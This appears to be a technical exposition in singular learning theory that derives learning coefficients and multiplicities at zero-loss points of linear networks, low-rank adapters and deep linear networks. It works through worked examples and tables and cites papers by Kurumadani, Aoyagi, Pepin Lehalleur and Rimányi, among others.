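A direct proof also gives m. Use coordinates (v, t), where v has c entries and is zero on W₀, and t varies along W₀. Since K and its first derivatives vanish at v = 0, Taylor's theorem gives K = vᵀA(v, t)v, where A is a symmetric matrix that varies smoothly. At the point itself, A is half the Hessian in the v directions, so it is positive definite, and it stays so nearby. It therefore has a smooth positive square root, and we can replace v by u = A^(1/2)v. In these coordinates,

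K = u₁² + … + u_c².

This is the Morse–Bott lemma for a minimum. K does not depend on t, so the sum rule gives λ = c/2 and m = 1.

At these points, λ is half the number of parameters that the loss constrains. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this count for a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions, with twelve weights and six biases. In one solution the six weight vectors form a hexagon, and only a rotation of the whole figure is free, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In another, five vectors form a pentagon, and the sixth vector's two weights and bias are also free, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The two solutions have different losses, and each λ describes how the loss grows above that solution's own value.

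Whether a point is Morse–Bott can depend on the loss. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) studies the training loss of networks fitted to samples from a target network. Each hidden unit of the target has one incoming weight per input and one outgoing weight. With at most as many samples as the target has weights, the training loss is Morse–Bott near every parameter that reproduces the target. With enough samples, it is not Morse–Bott along some branches of the zero-loss set.

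### When λ is and is not half the codimension

λ can be less than half the codimension even where the zero-loss set is smooth, because K may grow more slowly than quadratically away from the set. In the plane, K = x⁴ is zero on a line of codimension 1, but λ is ¼ rather than ½ at every point of the line. The same happens in more variables with K = u² + v² + t⁴ and any number of further free directions. The zero-loss set is flat and has codimension 3, the Hessian has rank 2, and λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4. This lies between the lower bound of 1, half the rank, and the upper bound of 3/2, half the codimension. Duplicated hidden units can produce smooth zero-loss sets with the same slow growth.

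Conversely, λ can be half the codimension where W₀ is not a manifold, as at the centre of the cross, where m = 2, and at the origin of b²(a₁² + a₂²), a small linear network, where m = 1. So a point need not be Morse–Bott even if λ = c/2 and m = 1. It must be Morse–Bott if λ equals the lower bound, because λ_χ is then zero, which happens only if the residual vanishes identically. The splitting lemma then leaves a sum of s squares, so W₀ is smooth there.

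| Excess loss K and point | Shape of W₀ there | (Hessian rank)/2 | λ | (Codimension)/2 | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v², t free | Smooth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴, y free | Smooth | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u² + v² + t⁴ | Smooth | 1 | 5/4 | 3/2 | 1 |
| x²(x² + y²), origin | Smooth | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (y² − x³)², tip | Cusp | 0 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁w₂)², origin | Two lines crossing | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
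| b²(a₁² + a₂²), origin | Plane and line crossing | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the fourth row, W₀ is a smooth line and λ is half the codimension, but m rises to 2 at the origin. Near any other point of the line, K is within constant factors of x². At the origin, the coefficient x² + y² falls to zero, which produces a logarithm, as at a crossing.

### Kurumadani's formula for nonsingular points

A nonsingular point of W₀ is one near which W₀ is a smooth manifold. If such a point is not Morse–Bott, λ depends on how fast K grows in the flat directions. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a formula for λ at isolated zero-loss points. Kurumadani calls a model semi-regular at a point if the Fisher information matrix there has nonzero rank. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) extends the formula to smooth zero-loss sets of any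 dimension.

Choose c coordinates θ that are zero on W₀ and coordinates τ that vary along it. The formula uses the log-likelihood ratio f, the logarithm of the true probability of an observation divided by the probability under the model. It assumes that, after a suitable change of coordinates:

- The first derivatives of f in s of the θ directions are linearly independent as random variables.
- In the other c − s directions, all derivatives of f below some order q vanish on W₀ near the point.
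- For every nonzero combination of these other directions, the term of order q is linearly independent of the s first derivatives.

The result is

λ = ½(s + (c − s)/q), with m = 1.

Each of the s directions counts as a full parameter, and each of the others counts as 1/q of one. This follows from the splitting lemma. The residual is within constant factors of |y|^(2q), where y has c − s entries, and the region |y|^(2q) < ε has a volume proportional to ε^((c−s)/(2q)). If q = 1, then s = c and the point is Morse–Bott. One can check the assumptions from derivatives of f, without expanding K or using blow-ups.

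Kurumadani's example is a mixture of two binomial distributions, each for two trials, with weights ½ + τ and ½ − τ. The true distribution is a single binomial with success probability ½. If both components have this probability, the weights do not affect the distribution, so W₀ contains a line along which only τ varies. Changing the weighted average of the two success probabilities affects the distribution to first order, while moving them apart with the average fixed affects it only to second order. Hence c = 2, s = 1 and q = 2. This gives λ = ½(1 + ½) = ¾, which is less than half the codimension, 1.

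The third assumption can fail even at a nonsingular point. For K = y⁴ + z⁶, the lowest-order functions are y² and z³, so q = 2, but the second-order term vanishes in the z direction. The formula gives ½, whereas the sum rule gives ¼ + 1/6 = 5/12. In such cases the formula gives only an upper bound on λ at that point.

It can also fail where W₀ is singular. In the binomial mixture, suppose one component has weight τ near zero. At τ = 0, its success probability can take any value without changing the distribution, so another piece of W₀ passes through the point. The second-order term contains the factor τ, so it vanishes at τ = 0, which violates the third assumption. The splitting lemma still applies. If δ is the difference between that component's success probability and ½, the residual is τ²δ⁴, which has learning coefficient ¼, and λ is again ¾.

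The exact λ at a nonsingular point is only an upper bound on the smallest λ, because a singular point may have a lower λ, as the tip of the cusp does. Kurumadani therefore recommends trying different nonsingular points to tighten the bound.

The bound is exact if the formula applies everywhere on W₀. Kurumadani checked that it does for a linear network with one input, two hidden units and two outputs, when the true function is not zero. At every zero-loss point, c = s = 2 and q = 1, so λ = 1.

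## How does the coefficient vary across a linear network with one hidden layer?

In the small linear network that Kurumadani checked, every zero-loss point has λ = 1. At other sizes of the same model, λ can change from point to point, and the ranks of the two weight matrices determine its value.

### The model and its strata

A linear network with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs computes y = BAx plus Gaussian noise, where A is the H×N matrix of incoming weights and B is the M×H matrix of outgoing weights. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression because the rank of BA cannot exceed H. Let T be the true matrix and r its rank. Kurumadani shows that when the noise has variance 1, the excess loss K is half the average of ‖(BA − T)x‖² over the inputs. If no linear combination of the inputs is always zero, K is within constant factors of the sum of the squared entries of BA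 − T, and W₀ is the set of pairs (A, B) with BA = T.

Any invertible H×H matrix g turns a zero-loss pair (A, B) into another zero-loss pair, (gA, Bg⁻¹), with the same product. This is an invertible change of coordinates that preserves K, so both pairs have the same λ and m. It also preserves the rank a of A and the rank b of B, which define the strata of zero-loss points.

Only some pairs of ranks (a, b) occur. Both ranks are at least r, since BA has rank r. B also sends an (a − r)-dimensional subspace of A's image to zero, and the kernel of B has dimension H − b, so a − r ≤ H − b, or equivalently a + b ≤ H + r.

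### From the two ranks to λ

We can compute λ at any of these points with the splitting lemma from the previous section. We first count the independent first-order changes in BA, then find the residual singularity.

Suppose that A changes by a small matrix dA and B by dB. To first order, the product changes by B·dA + dB·A. Choose coordinates in which N − a of the inputs are ones that A sends to zero, and M − b of the outputs are ones that B never reaches. The entries of BA that link these inputs to these outputs form an (M − b)×(N − a) block. Inside the block both first-order terms vanish, because B·dA cannot reach the outputs and dB·A is zero on the inputs. Every entry outside the block can change to first order, independently of the others. The rank of the Hessian is therefore

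s = MN − (M − b)(N − a).

Inside the block, only the second-order term dB·dA remains. It carries a signal from one of the inputs into the hidden layer and from there to one of the outputs. For the residual we hold the first-order changes at zero, which restricts the path in two ways. The condition B·dA = 0 on these inputs keeps the signal inside the kernel of B, which has H − b dimensions. The condition dB·A = 0 on these outputs means that dB ignores the image of A. The kernel and the image share a − r dimensions, so the signal can pass through only

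h = (H − b) − (a − r) = H − a − b + r

hidden dimensions. These are spare dimensions that neither matrix uses at the chosen point.

The residual is therefore the squared norm of a product QP, where P is an h×(N − a) matrix and Q is an (M − b)×h matrix, both zero at the point. Solving the conditions exactly rather than to first order only adds a second-order term to P, which a change of coordinates absorbs. So the residual is the loss of a smaller linear network whose target is zero, taken at the point where all its weights are zero. Writing λ₀(M, N, H) for the coefficient at the all-zero point of a network with target zero, we get

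λ = [MN − (M − b)(N − a)]/2 + λ₀(M − b, N − a, H − a − b + r).

The multiplicity m is that of the smaller network. If any of the three sizes is zero, there is no residual, so λ₀ = 0 and m = 1.

### The all-zero point

We still need to find λ₀(M, N, H), the exponent for K = ‖BA‖² near A = 0 and B = 0. Let t = √ε, and let s be a whole number between 0 and the smaller of N and H (unrelated to the Hessian). The H×N matrices of rank s form a set of codimension (N − s)(H − s), so the matrices A within a distance of about t from it have a volume proportional to t^((N−s)(H−s)). Such an A has s singular values of ordinary size and the others of size t or less. For BA to have size t, each of the M rows of B must be nearly perpendicular to s directions, which multiplies the volume by t^(sM). The low-loss volume is therefore at least a constant times t^((N−s)(H−s)+sM).

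Nothing in between does better. If the singular values of A have sizes t^x₁, t^x₂ and so on, the region contributes a power of t whose exponent is linear in the x's, as long as they lie between 0 and 1. A linear function has its minimum at a corner, where each singular value is either of ordinary size or of size t. Hence

λ₀(M, N, H) = ½ · min over s of [sM + (N − s)(H − s)].

If two neighbouring values of s tie for the minimum, the exponent does not depend on one of the x's. All intermediate sizes of that singular value then contribute equally, which produces a logarithm and m = 2, as the strips around the cross did.

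Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) established the learning coefficient of this model for all sizes and true ranks in *Stochastic complexities of reduced rank regression in Bayesian estimation*, and Ferry and colleagues restate their result as a minimum of this kind. For target zero, solving the minimisation gives two cases:

- If none of the three sizes exceeds the sum of the other two, λ₀ = [2(HM + HN + MN) − M² − N² − H²]/8 and m = 1 when M + N + H is even. When the sum is odd, λ₀ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2.
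- If one size exceeds the sum of the other two, λ₀ is half the product of the two smaller sizes, and m = 1.

The formula is symmetric in the three sizes, although the hidden layer plays a different role from the inputs and outputs. With M = N = H = 1, the loss is a²b² and the formula gives λ₀ = ½ and m = 2, which are the values at the centre of the cross. With two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, it gives λ₀ = ½ and m = 1, which are the values for b²(a₁² + a₂²).

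### Two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs

The smallest square network shows most of what can happen. It has eight parameters, and a regular model with eight parameters would have λ = 4. The table lists every stratum of the zero-loss set for each possible true rank. The fifth column gives the sizes M − b, N − a and h.

| True rank r | Ranks of A and B | Dimension of stratum | Hessian rank | Sizes of residual network | λ | m |
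|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 | None | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2, 0 | 4 | 4 | None | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 2 | 4 | 4 | None | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2, 1 or 1, 2 | 4 | 4 | None | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | None | 2 | 1 |

When the target is zero, W₀ has three components. The largest has dimension 5, and at a generic point on it, A and B both have rank 1 and B annihilates the image of A. The other two components, given by B = 0 and A = 0, each have dimension 4.

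The points where A is invertible and B = 0 are among the least degenerate. A stays invertible under small changes, so near such a point BA is zero exactly when B = 0, whatever the entries of A. K is therefore within constant factors of the sum of the squares of B's four entries, which gives λ = 4/2 = 2. Only one component of the set of minima passes through such a point, and it is not the largest.

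At points of that component where A has rank 1, the ranks are (1, 0) and λ drops to 3/2. Two entries of B still have to vanish to first order, which contributes 1 to λ. The residual is p²(q₁² + q₂²), where p is the small singular value of A and the q's are the other two directions in B. Its zero set is the crossing of a plane and a line from the earlier example with one hidden unit. The line q₁ = q₂ = 0 belongs to the component B = 0, and the plane p = 0 belongs to the five-dimensional one. The crossing has the plane's coefficient, ½, so λ = 1 + ½.

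The all-zero point has the same λ as generic points of the largest component, even though all three components meet there and every second derivative of K vanishes, which might suggest a smaller value. The reason lies in the singular values of A. For 2×2 matrices, their density is proportional to σ₁² − σ₂², where σ₁ is the larger. A given σ₁ well above t restricts B by a factor of (t/σ₁)², which cancels the growth of the density. Integrating over σ₂ contributes another factor of t. So the part of the low-loss region with σ₁ between ρ and 2ρ has a volume proportional to ρt³. Each halving of the distance therefore adds half as much volume as the one before, whereas around the centre of the cross each halving adds the same area. Most of the low-loss volume in a small ball around the all-zero point thus lies away from the point, along the five-dimensional component, so the volume has the same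 exponent as at generic points of that component.

The flatness of K at the all-zero point does not change this. Blowing up that point alone gives a ratio of 8/4 = 2, because there are eight parameters and the loss has degree 4, and this ratio is larger than 3/2.

If the true matrix T has rank 1 instead, λ is 2 everywhere on W₀, but m varies. Where both weight matrices have rank 1, one hidden dimension is spare, with one incoming and one outgoing weight. The allowed values of these two weights form a cross, so two four-dimensional pieces of W₀ meet there and m rises to 2. If T is invertible, both weight matrices must be invertible too, and W₀ is a smooth manifold on which λ and m are constant.

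### Half the codimension everywhere

For each s, the quantity sM + (N − s)(H − s) is the codimension of the set where A has rank s and BA = 0. So λ₀ is half the codimension of the largest piece of the zero-loss set through the all-zero point. Adding the first-order directions preserves this relation, so at every zero-loss point of a network with one hidden layer, λ is half the codimension of the largest piece through that point. The upper bound from the previous section is exact here, although many of the points are not Morse–Bott.

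This agrees with a theorem that Hitchcock and Hoogland state for linear networks whose layers all have the same width, building on work by Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. By the theorem, λ at a point is half the smallest codimension among the maximal combinations of ranks that are at least as large as the point's own. In the 2×2×2 network with target zero, the maximal pairs are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), with codimensions 3, 4 and 4. The pair (1, 0) lies below (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the theorem gives λ = 3/2. It also reproduces the other five values in the table. For one hidden layer, the rank formula extends the result to unequal widths.

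Hitchcock and Hoogland add that the most degenerate points have a multiplicity above one. With one hidden layer and equal widths d, this is true only if d − r is odd. For example, the all-zero point of the 2×2×2 network has multiplicity m = 1.

### When the coefficient varies, and by how much

The smallest λ always occurs where A and B have no more rank than they need, a = b = r, although points with higher ranks can share it, as in the 2×2×2 network with target zero. Ferry and colleagues call the points with a = b = r equal-rank points. Their proof uses the changes of basis g. If A has extra rank, part of its image lies in the kernel of B, and a suitable sequence of g's shrinks that part of A towards zero without affecting the product. Another part of the same g's shrinks any extra rank of B. The coefficient stays the same along the way, and it cannot rise at the limit, which is an equal-rank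 point. All equal-rank points with the same product have the same λ and m. For these points the rank formula becomes

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ₀(M − r, N − r, H − r),

which is Aoyagi and Watanabe's value for the model as a whole.

λ never exceeds MN/2, half the number of entries in T. It reaches this value wherever A has rank N or B has rank M, because every entry of the product can then change to first order. In a square network with all widths equal to d, the gap between the largest and smallest λ is (d − r)²/8 when d − r is even and ((d − r)² − 1)/8 when it is odd. When d = 100, λ ranges from 3,750 to 5,000 if the target is zero, and from 4,987.5 to 5,000 if the target has rank 90.

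Neither λ nor m varies when r equals M, N or H, because at least one of the weight matrices then has the same rank at every zero-loss point and no residual is possible. Kurumadani's network is an example, since it has one input and a true matrix of rank 1.

The coefficient is also constant when the hidden layer has at least M + N − r units. The number of spare dimensions h is then at least (M − b) + (N − a) at every zero-loss point, so λ₀ is half of (M − b)(N − a). Adding this to the first term of the rank formula gives λ = MN/2 everywhere. The smallest example has one input, two hidden units, one output and a target of zero. Its loss is (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂)², which is zero on a cone with a singular tip, yet λ = ½ and m = 1 everywhere on the cone, including the tip.

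For all other sizes, λ or m varies. At least two components meet at the equal-rank points. Either their codimensions differ, so λ differs between them, or exactly two components have the same codimension and m rises to 2 where they meet.

### Low-rank adaptation inside a larger network

The rank formula assumes that the data determine every entry of BA, which can fail when the linear network is part of a larger model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), BA is the update to a frozen M×N weight matrix, and H is the rank of the adapter. Ferry and colleagues analyse one adapted layer of a network whose single output depends linearly on BA.

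Two vectors determine the effect of an update for each input x. The forward vector h(x) holds the activations that enter the adapted layer, and the backward vector g(x) holds the derivatives of the network's output with respect to what the layer produces. Changing entry (i, j) of the weight matrix by a small amount changes the output by gᵢ(x)hⱼ(x) times that amount. The products gᵢhⱼ form an M×N matrix of features. Ferry and colleagues call the matrix C of average products between these features the forward–backward covariance. If S is the difference between BA and the true update, written out as a vector, then

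K = ½ SᵀCS.

An update in the kernel of C has no effect observable in the data. For instance, if gᵢ and hⱼ are never both nonzero on the same input, entry (i, j) is undetectable.

When C is positive definite, K is within constant factors of the squared norm of S, and the classical values apply. C is positive definite if, for example, the forward and backward vectors are independent and neither is confined to a subspace. The difference S has rank at most H + r, where r is the rank of the true update, so the classical values also apply if the kernel of C contains no nonzero matrix of rank H + r or less. A singular C can meet this weaker condition only when H + r is less than both M and N.

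If the kernel contains relevant directions, λ falls. Let κ be the number of independent first-order changes in BA that the data cannot detect at an equal-rank point. Each would contribute ½ to λ if the data could detect it. Instead, it can affect K only through higher-order terms, and Ferry and colleagues prove that it contributes at most ¼. So λ is at least κ/4 below the classical value for an update of the same rank.

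Their smallest example is a rank-one adapter for a 2×2 matrix, with

BA = (b₁a₁, b₁a₂; b₂a₁, b₂a₂),

where the semicolon separates the rows. In the true update, the top-left entry is 1 and the others are zero. If the data reveal all four entries, λ = 3/2 at every zero-loss point, since H = r. If they do not reveal b₁a₂, λ drops to 1 at the true parameter. If they reveal neither b₁a₂ nor b₂a₁, K is within constant factors of (a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂)², which again gives λ = 1, but with m = 2. In this last case W₀ contains a crossing at a₂ = b₂ = 0, and m is 1 elsewhere. The frozen part of the network has therefore created variation that the adapter alone would not have.

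### When the true parameter is not the most degenerate

An undetectable direction also enlarges W₀. It can contain updates that differ from the true one, and these need not have the same rank. Ferry and colleagues construct an example with a 3×3 matrix, an adapter of rank 2 and a true update of rank 1. The kernel of C has three dimensions, with coordinates s₁, s₂ and s₃, and the true update lies at the origin. The adapter can represent an update only if its determinant is zero. Within the kernel, the determinant is

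−s₂s₃(1 + 2s₁),

so the indistinguishable updates form three planes. Two of them cross at the true update, where the equal-rank parameters have λ = 3 and m = 2. All three meet at s₁ = −½, s₂ = s₃ = 0. The update there has rank 2, and its parameters have λ = 3 and m = 3.

The coefficient of the whole model is therefore (λ, m) = (3, 3), which the true parameter does not attain. In this example, however, the two points have the same λ and differ only in m. With a positive definite C, the true parameter would have λ = 7/2.

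λ can also drop strictly, as an even simpler model shows. Consider a rank-one adapter for a 3×3 matrix, whose update has entries bᵢaⱼ. Suppose that the true update has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and that the data include every entry except that corner. K is then within constant factors of the sum of bᵢ²aⱼ² over all pairs other than (1, 1). At the true parameter a = b = (1, 0, 0), K grows quadratically in a₂, a₃, b₂ and b₃, so λ = 2. But the zero update fits equally well. At b = 0 with every entry of a nonzero, K is within constant factors of b₁² + b₂² + b₃², so λ = 3/2. The stratum of rank 0 has more parameters per update than the stratum of the true rank, because a can be anything when b is zero.

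### Evidence from trained networks

Ferry and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling, to see whether undetectable directions matter in practice. In one experiment, they generated data from the features of a frozen random network with four hidden layers of 12 units. When the true update and the adapter both had rank 2, the estimates were below the classical value in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. These estimates matched a count of the first-order directions alone, which suggests that the residual was negligible. With an adapter of rank 8 and a true update of rank 1, the estimates were far above that count but still below the classical value, as the theory predicts when an adapter has spare rank.

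The difference was much larger in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. For a rank-8 adapter on one of its 768×768 matrices, the classical value is 8·(768 + 768 − 8)/2 = 6,112 if the true update also has rank 8. All the estimates were below 256. But the experiment used only 512 sentence pairs with one output each, which can constrain at most 512 directions, each adding ½ to the coefficient, for a total of 256. The low estimates therefore partly reflect the sample size and do not show how many directions would remain undetectable with unlimited data.

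The calculated coefficients also rely on a linear approximation. When Ferry and colleagues adapted networks to rotated images of digits, this approximation was accurate early in training, but its relative error eventually grew to order 1. The coefficients therefore describe adapters close to the pretrained weights better than they describe fully trained ones.

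## What changes when a linear network has more layers?

A deep linear network with N layers multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, giving y = W_N…W₂W₁x plus noise. When N = 2, the network has one hidden layer, and the ranks of the two matrices determine λ and m. In deeper networks, λ and m also depend on how the image of each matrix intersects the kernels of the later ones.

### Rank patterns

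Layer 0 is the input, layer N is the output, and layer i has width dᵢ. Let r_ij be the rank of W_j…W_(i+1), the product of the matrices between layers i and j. The rank pattern of a parameter is the list of all these ranks. With three matrices, it consists of the ranks of W₁, W₂, W₃, W₂W₁, W₃W₂ and W₃W₂W₁. At a zero-loss point the full product equals the target matrix T, so r_0N equals the true rank r.

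As in the network with one hidden layer, changes of basis preserve the ranks. They also preserve λ and m if they leave the target unchanged. Here they act on every layer, including the input and output. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi use Gabriel's theorem, a classification of chains of linear maps, to show that, conversely, a change of basis connects any two parameters with the same rank pattern. The zero-loss set therefore has finitely many strata, one for each possible pattern. Finiteness would fail if all the layers shared one square matrix and one basis, because the matrix's eigenvalues could vary continuously and no change of basis would alter them.

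A picture helps with the possible patterns. In suitable bases, every weight matrix contains only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. The coordinates of the layers then form threads. Each thread begins at some layer, runs through consecutive layers and ends, and r_ij is the number of threads that pass through both layer i and layer j. The number that begin exactly at i and end exactly at j is

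r_ij − r_(i,j+1) − r_(i−1,j) + r_(i−1,j+1),

where ranks that refer to layers outside the network count as zero. A list of ranks occurs in some network exactly when none of these numbers is negative.

### The smallest coefficient

Aoyagi (2024) calculated the smallest λ on the zero-loss set for any widths and any attainable true rank, in *Consideration on the learning efficiency of multiple-layered neural networks with linear units*. To use the formula, subtract r from every width and sort the results. Keep the smallest ℓ + 1 of them, where ℓ is the largest number for which their sum is at least ℓ times the largest one kept. Let S be the sum of the kept values, Q the sum of their squares, and a the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. Then

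λ = r(d₀ + d_N − r)/2 + [(S² + a(ℓ − a))/ℓ − Q]/4.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found a much simpler description of this number, showing that the smallest λ is exactly half the codimension of the zero-loss set. They calculated the codimension by counting strata and their dimensions, then compared the two formulas, so their proof still depends on Aoyagi's calculation of λ.

For a general analytic loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore describe deep linear networks as "mildly singular". Hitchcock and Hoogland use these networks to test samplers, and add that experiments on them cover only part of the degeneracy possible in other models.

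When the target is zero, the codimension of the zero-loss set does not depend on the order of the widths. A network with widths 2, 3, 2 has 12 parameters and one with widths 2, 2, 3 has 10, but the codimension is 4 in both, so the smallest λ is 2. *The Main Reasons for Matrices Multiplying to Zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) describes the largest components explicitly for any widths. One of its examples has widths 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 and five components of codimension 19. The formula uses all six widths, with S = 34, Q = 194 and a = 4, and gives λ = 9.5. A regular model with the same number of parameters, 163, would have λ = 81.5.

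The multiplicity that belongs to the smallest λ is

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The theorem in Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's paper omits the final 1. The chain of N scalar weights with target zero shows that the 1 is necessary. In that case ℓ = N and a = 1, so the printed formula gives m = N − 1 at the origin, but the product rule gives m = N. The printed formula would also give m = 0 whenever ℓ divides S. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) includes the 1. It also shows that adding biases to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs and leaves m unchanged, because the biases combine into a single output bias.

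### Why extra layers lower λ

Suppose every layer has width d. At a zero-loss point, r threads run from input to output, and the other d − r threads that start at the input must break before they reach the output. A deeper network has more places where they can break.

Finding the components of the zero-loss set means finding the rank patterns that no small change can raise without changing the rank of the full product. If one thread ends just before W_k and another begins just after it, a small new entry in W_k can join them. The join preserves the product's rank unless it completes a new thread from input to output. Because the widths are equal, as many threads end just before each matrix as begin just after it. The rank-preserving joins therefore run out only when every thread that ends at a break started at the input and every thread that begins after a break continues to the output.

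Each component thus corresponds to a list of whole numbers e₁, …, e_N, none negative, with sum d − r. At a generic point of the component, W_k has rank d − e_k. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula for the codimension of a stratum then simplifies to

codimension = d² − (the sum of e_k e_l over all pairs of different layers).

When the target is zero, the terms count conditions on the matrices. Reducing the rank of a d×d matrix by e_k takes e_k² conditions, and aligning the reductions in two different matrices takes another e_k e_l. Since the e's add up to d, the total is the expression above. Putting the whole reduction in one matrix therefore takes d² conditions, and spreading it across several takes fewer.

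The codimension is smallest when the e's are as equal as possible. With d = 100 and a target of zero, the smallest λ is 5,000 at depth one, 3,750 at depth two, 3,333.5 at depth three and 2,750 at depth ten. It stays at 2,525 from depth 100 onwards, because no matrix then has to lose more than one rank. In general, the smallest λ stops falling at depth d − r. The largest λ is d²/2 at every depth.

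The multiplicity m has no such limit. Once N exceeds d − r, m = (d − r)(N − d + r) + 1, which grows with every added layer as long as r is less than d. At width 100 and depth 1,000, with a target of zero, m is 90,001. The free energy term (m − 1) log log n would then exceed λ log n until n reached about 10⁸¹. These two terms alone would give a negative penalty at any realistic sample size, so the asymptotic expansion cannot describe such a network without the constants it omits.

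### What is known at an arbitrary point

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's equality concerns the smallest λ on the whole zero-loss set. In 2024 they wrote that they expected λ to equal half the local codimension at each point too, but they left the question for later work.

Hitchcock and Hoogland's theorem for equal widths, which reproduced the values for the 2×2×2 network, gives λ at each point, but they print no proof. The maximal rank patterns that it compares must all have the same true rank r, a condition that appears in their algorithm but not in the theorem. In terms of the numbers e_k, the theorem becomes

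λ = ½[d² − max(sum of e_k e_l over pairs of different layers)].

The maximum is over lists of e's that sum to d − r and that the point's rank pattern allows. For each run of consecutive matrices, from W_(i+1) to W_j, the e's in that run can sum to at most d − r_ij, the rank lost in the product of those matrices.

Part of the pointwise claim follows from proven results. At any point on one of the largest components, the general upper bound on λ, half the local codimension, equals the global minimum of λ, so λ must take that value. This argument holds for unequal widths too. When N = 2, the rank formula for one hidden layer also covers every point.

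λ is also known wherever every entry of the product can change independently to first order. As with two matrices, it is then half the number of entries, d₀d_N/2, and m = 1. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) gives the exact condition: at every hidden layer, either the product of the matrices before it has rank d₀ or the product of those after it has rank d_N. In a network with equal widths, this means that at most one weight matrix is singular.

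This leaves points in networks with three or more layers where the largest components do not pass and this first-order condition fails. Hitchcock and Hoogland's theorem gives a value at these points when the widths are equal. For unequal widths, the general statement is expected but not yet proved.

### Square layers of width two

With d = 2 and a target of zero, the zero-loss set has only two kinds of component. Either two matrices each have rank 1, which gives codimension 4 − 1 = 3, or one matrix is zero, which gives codimension 4.

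If all matrices but one are invertible, the remaining matrix must be zero. Every entry of the product can then change to first order, so λ = 2 and m = 1. At every other zero-loss point, at least two matrices are singular and a component of codimension 3 passes through the point. This holds even if one matrix is zero, because the rank pattern also allows that matrix and another singular one to lose one rank each. Therefore λ = 3/2 at all these points. This argument uses only the global minimum and the general upper bound, not Hitchcock and Hoogland's theorem.

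| Depth | Parameters | Strata | Components of codimension 3 | Smallest λ | m at the all-zero point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 27 | 3 | 3/2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 109 | 6 | 3/2 | 5 |

Adding layers beyond depth two changes only m, which is 2N − 3 at the all-zero point. At depth three, m equals the number of largest components, but at depth four it does not. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relation between the two numbers.

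The rise to m = 3 already occurs at points where no matrix is zero. Take

W₁ = diag(1, 0), W₂ = diag(0, 1), W₃ = diag(1, 0).

Each matrix has rank 1, and both W₂W₁ and W₃W₂ are zero. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's theorem, each e_k is therefore at most 1, and the e's of two neighbouring matrices can sum to 2. This allows the lists (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). All three have codimension 3, so λ = 3/2.

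A direct calculation confirms this value and also gives m. Smooth changes of basis bring any nearby set of weights into the form

W₁ = (1, 0; p, x), W₂ = (y, 0; 0, 1), W₃ = (1, q; 0, z),

where semicolons separate the rows and the five letters are small. The entries of the product are y + pq, qx, pz and xz. All of them must be smaller than about t = √ε. For given p and q, the first entry restricts y to an interval of length about t. If x and z are larger than t, the next two entries restrict q to a range of about t/|x| and p to a range of about t/|z|. So we need to integrate t³/(|x||z|) over the region where |xz| < t. On a logarithmic scale, this region is a triangle with two sides of length log(1/t), so the integral is proportional to t³(log(1/t))². That gives λ = 3/2 and m = 3. The values of x or z below t add only terms with fewer logarithms.

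Scaling down all the weight matrices doesn't change their ranks, so points of this kind exist arbitrarily close to the all-zero point. By semicontinuity, m is at least 3 at the all-zero point, and Aoyagi's formula gives exactly 3.

Now change the matrices to W₁ = W₂ = diag(1, 0) and W₃ = diag(0, 1). Their separate ranks are still 1, but W₂W₁ now has rank 1 too. This limits e₁ + e₂ to 1 and rules out the list (1, 1, 0). Two components of codimension 3 remain, and λ is again 3/2. Near this point K is within constant factors of

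u² + v² + (det W₁)²(det W₂)²,

where u and v are two further coordinates. The two determinants can vary independently, so the last term is the loss of a cross, and m = 2.

### Width three

At width two, the rank of W₂W₁ affected only m. With three layers of width three and a target of zero, it can also affect λ. Consider

W₁ = W₂ = diag(1, 1, 0), W₃ = diag(0, 0, 1).

Since W₂W₁ has rank 2, e₁ + e₂ can be at most 1, and e₃ can be at most 2 because the rank of W₃ has dropped by two. The e's must add up to 3, so (e₁, e₂, e₃) is either (1, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 2). Both have codimension 9 − 2 = 7, so Hitchcock and Hoogland's theorem gives λ = 7/2. The smallest λ in this network is 3, from the component where each matrix loses one rank, but that component does not pass through this point. The global result therefore shows only that λ lies between 3 and 7/2.

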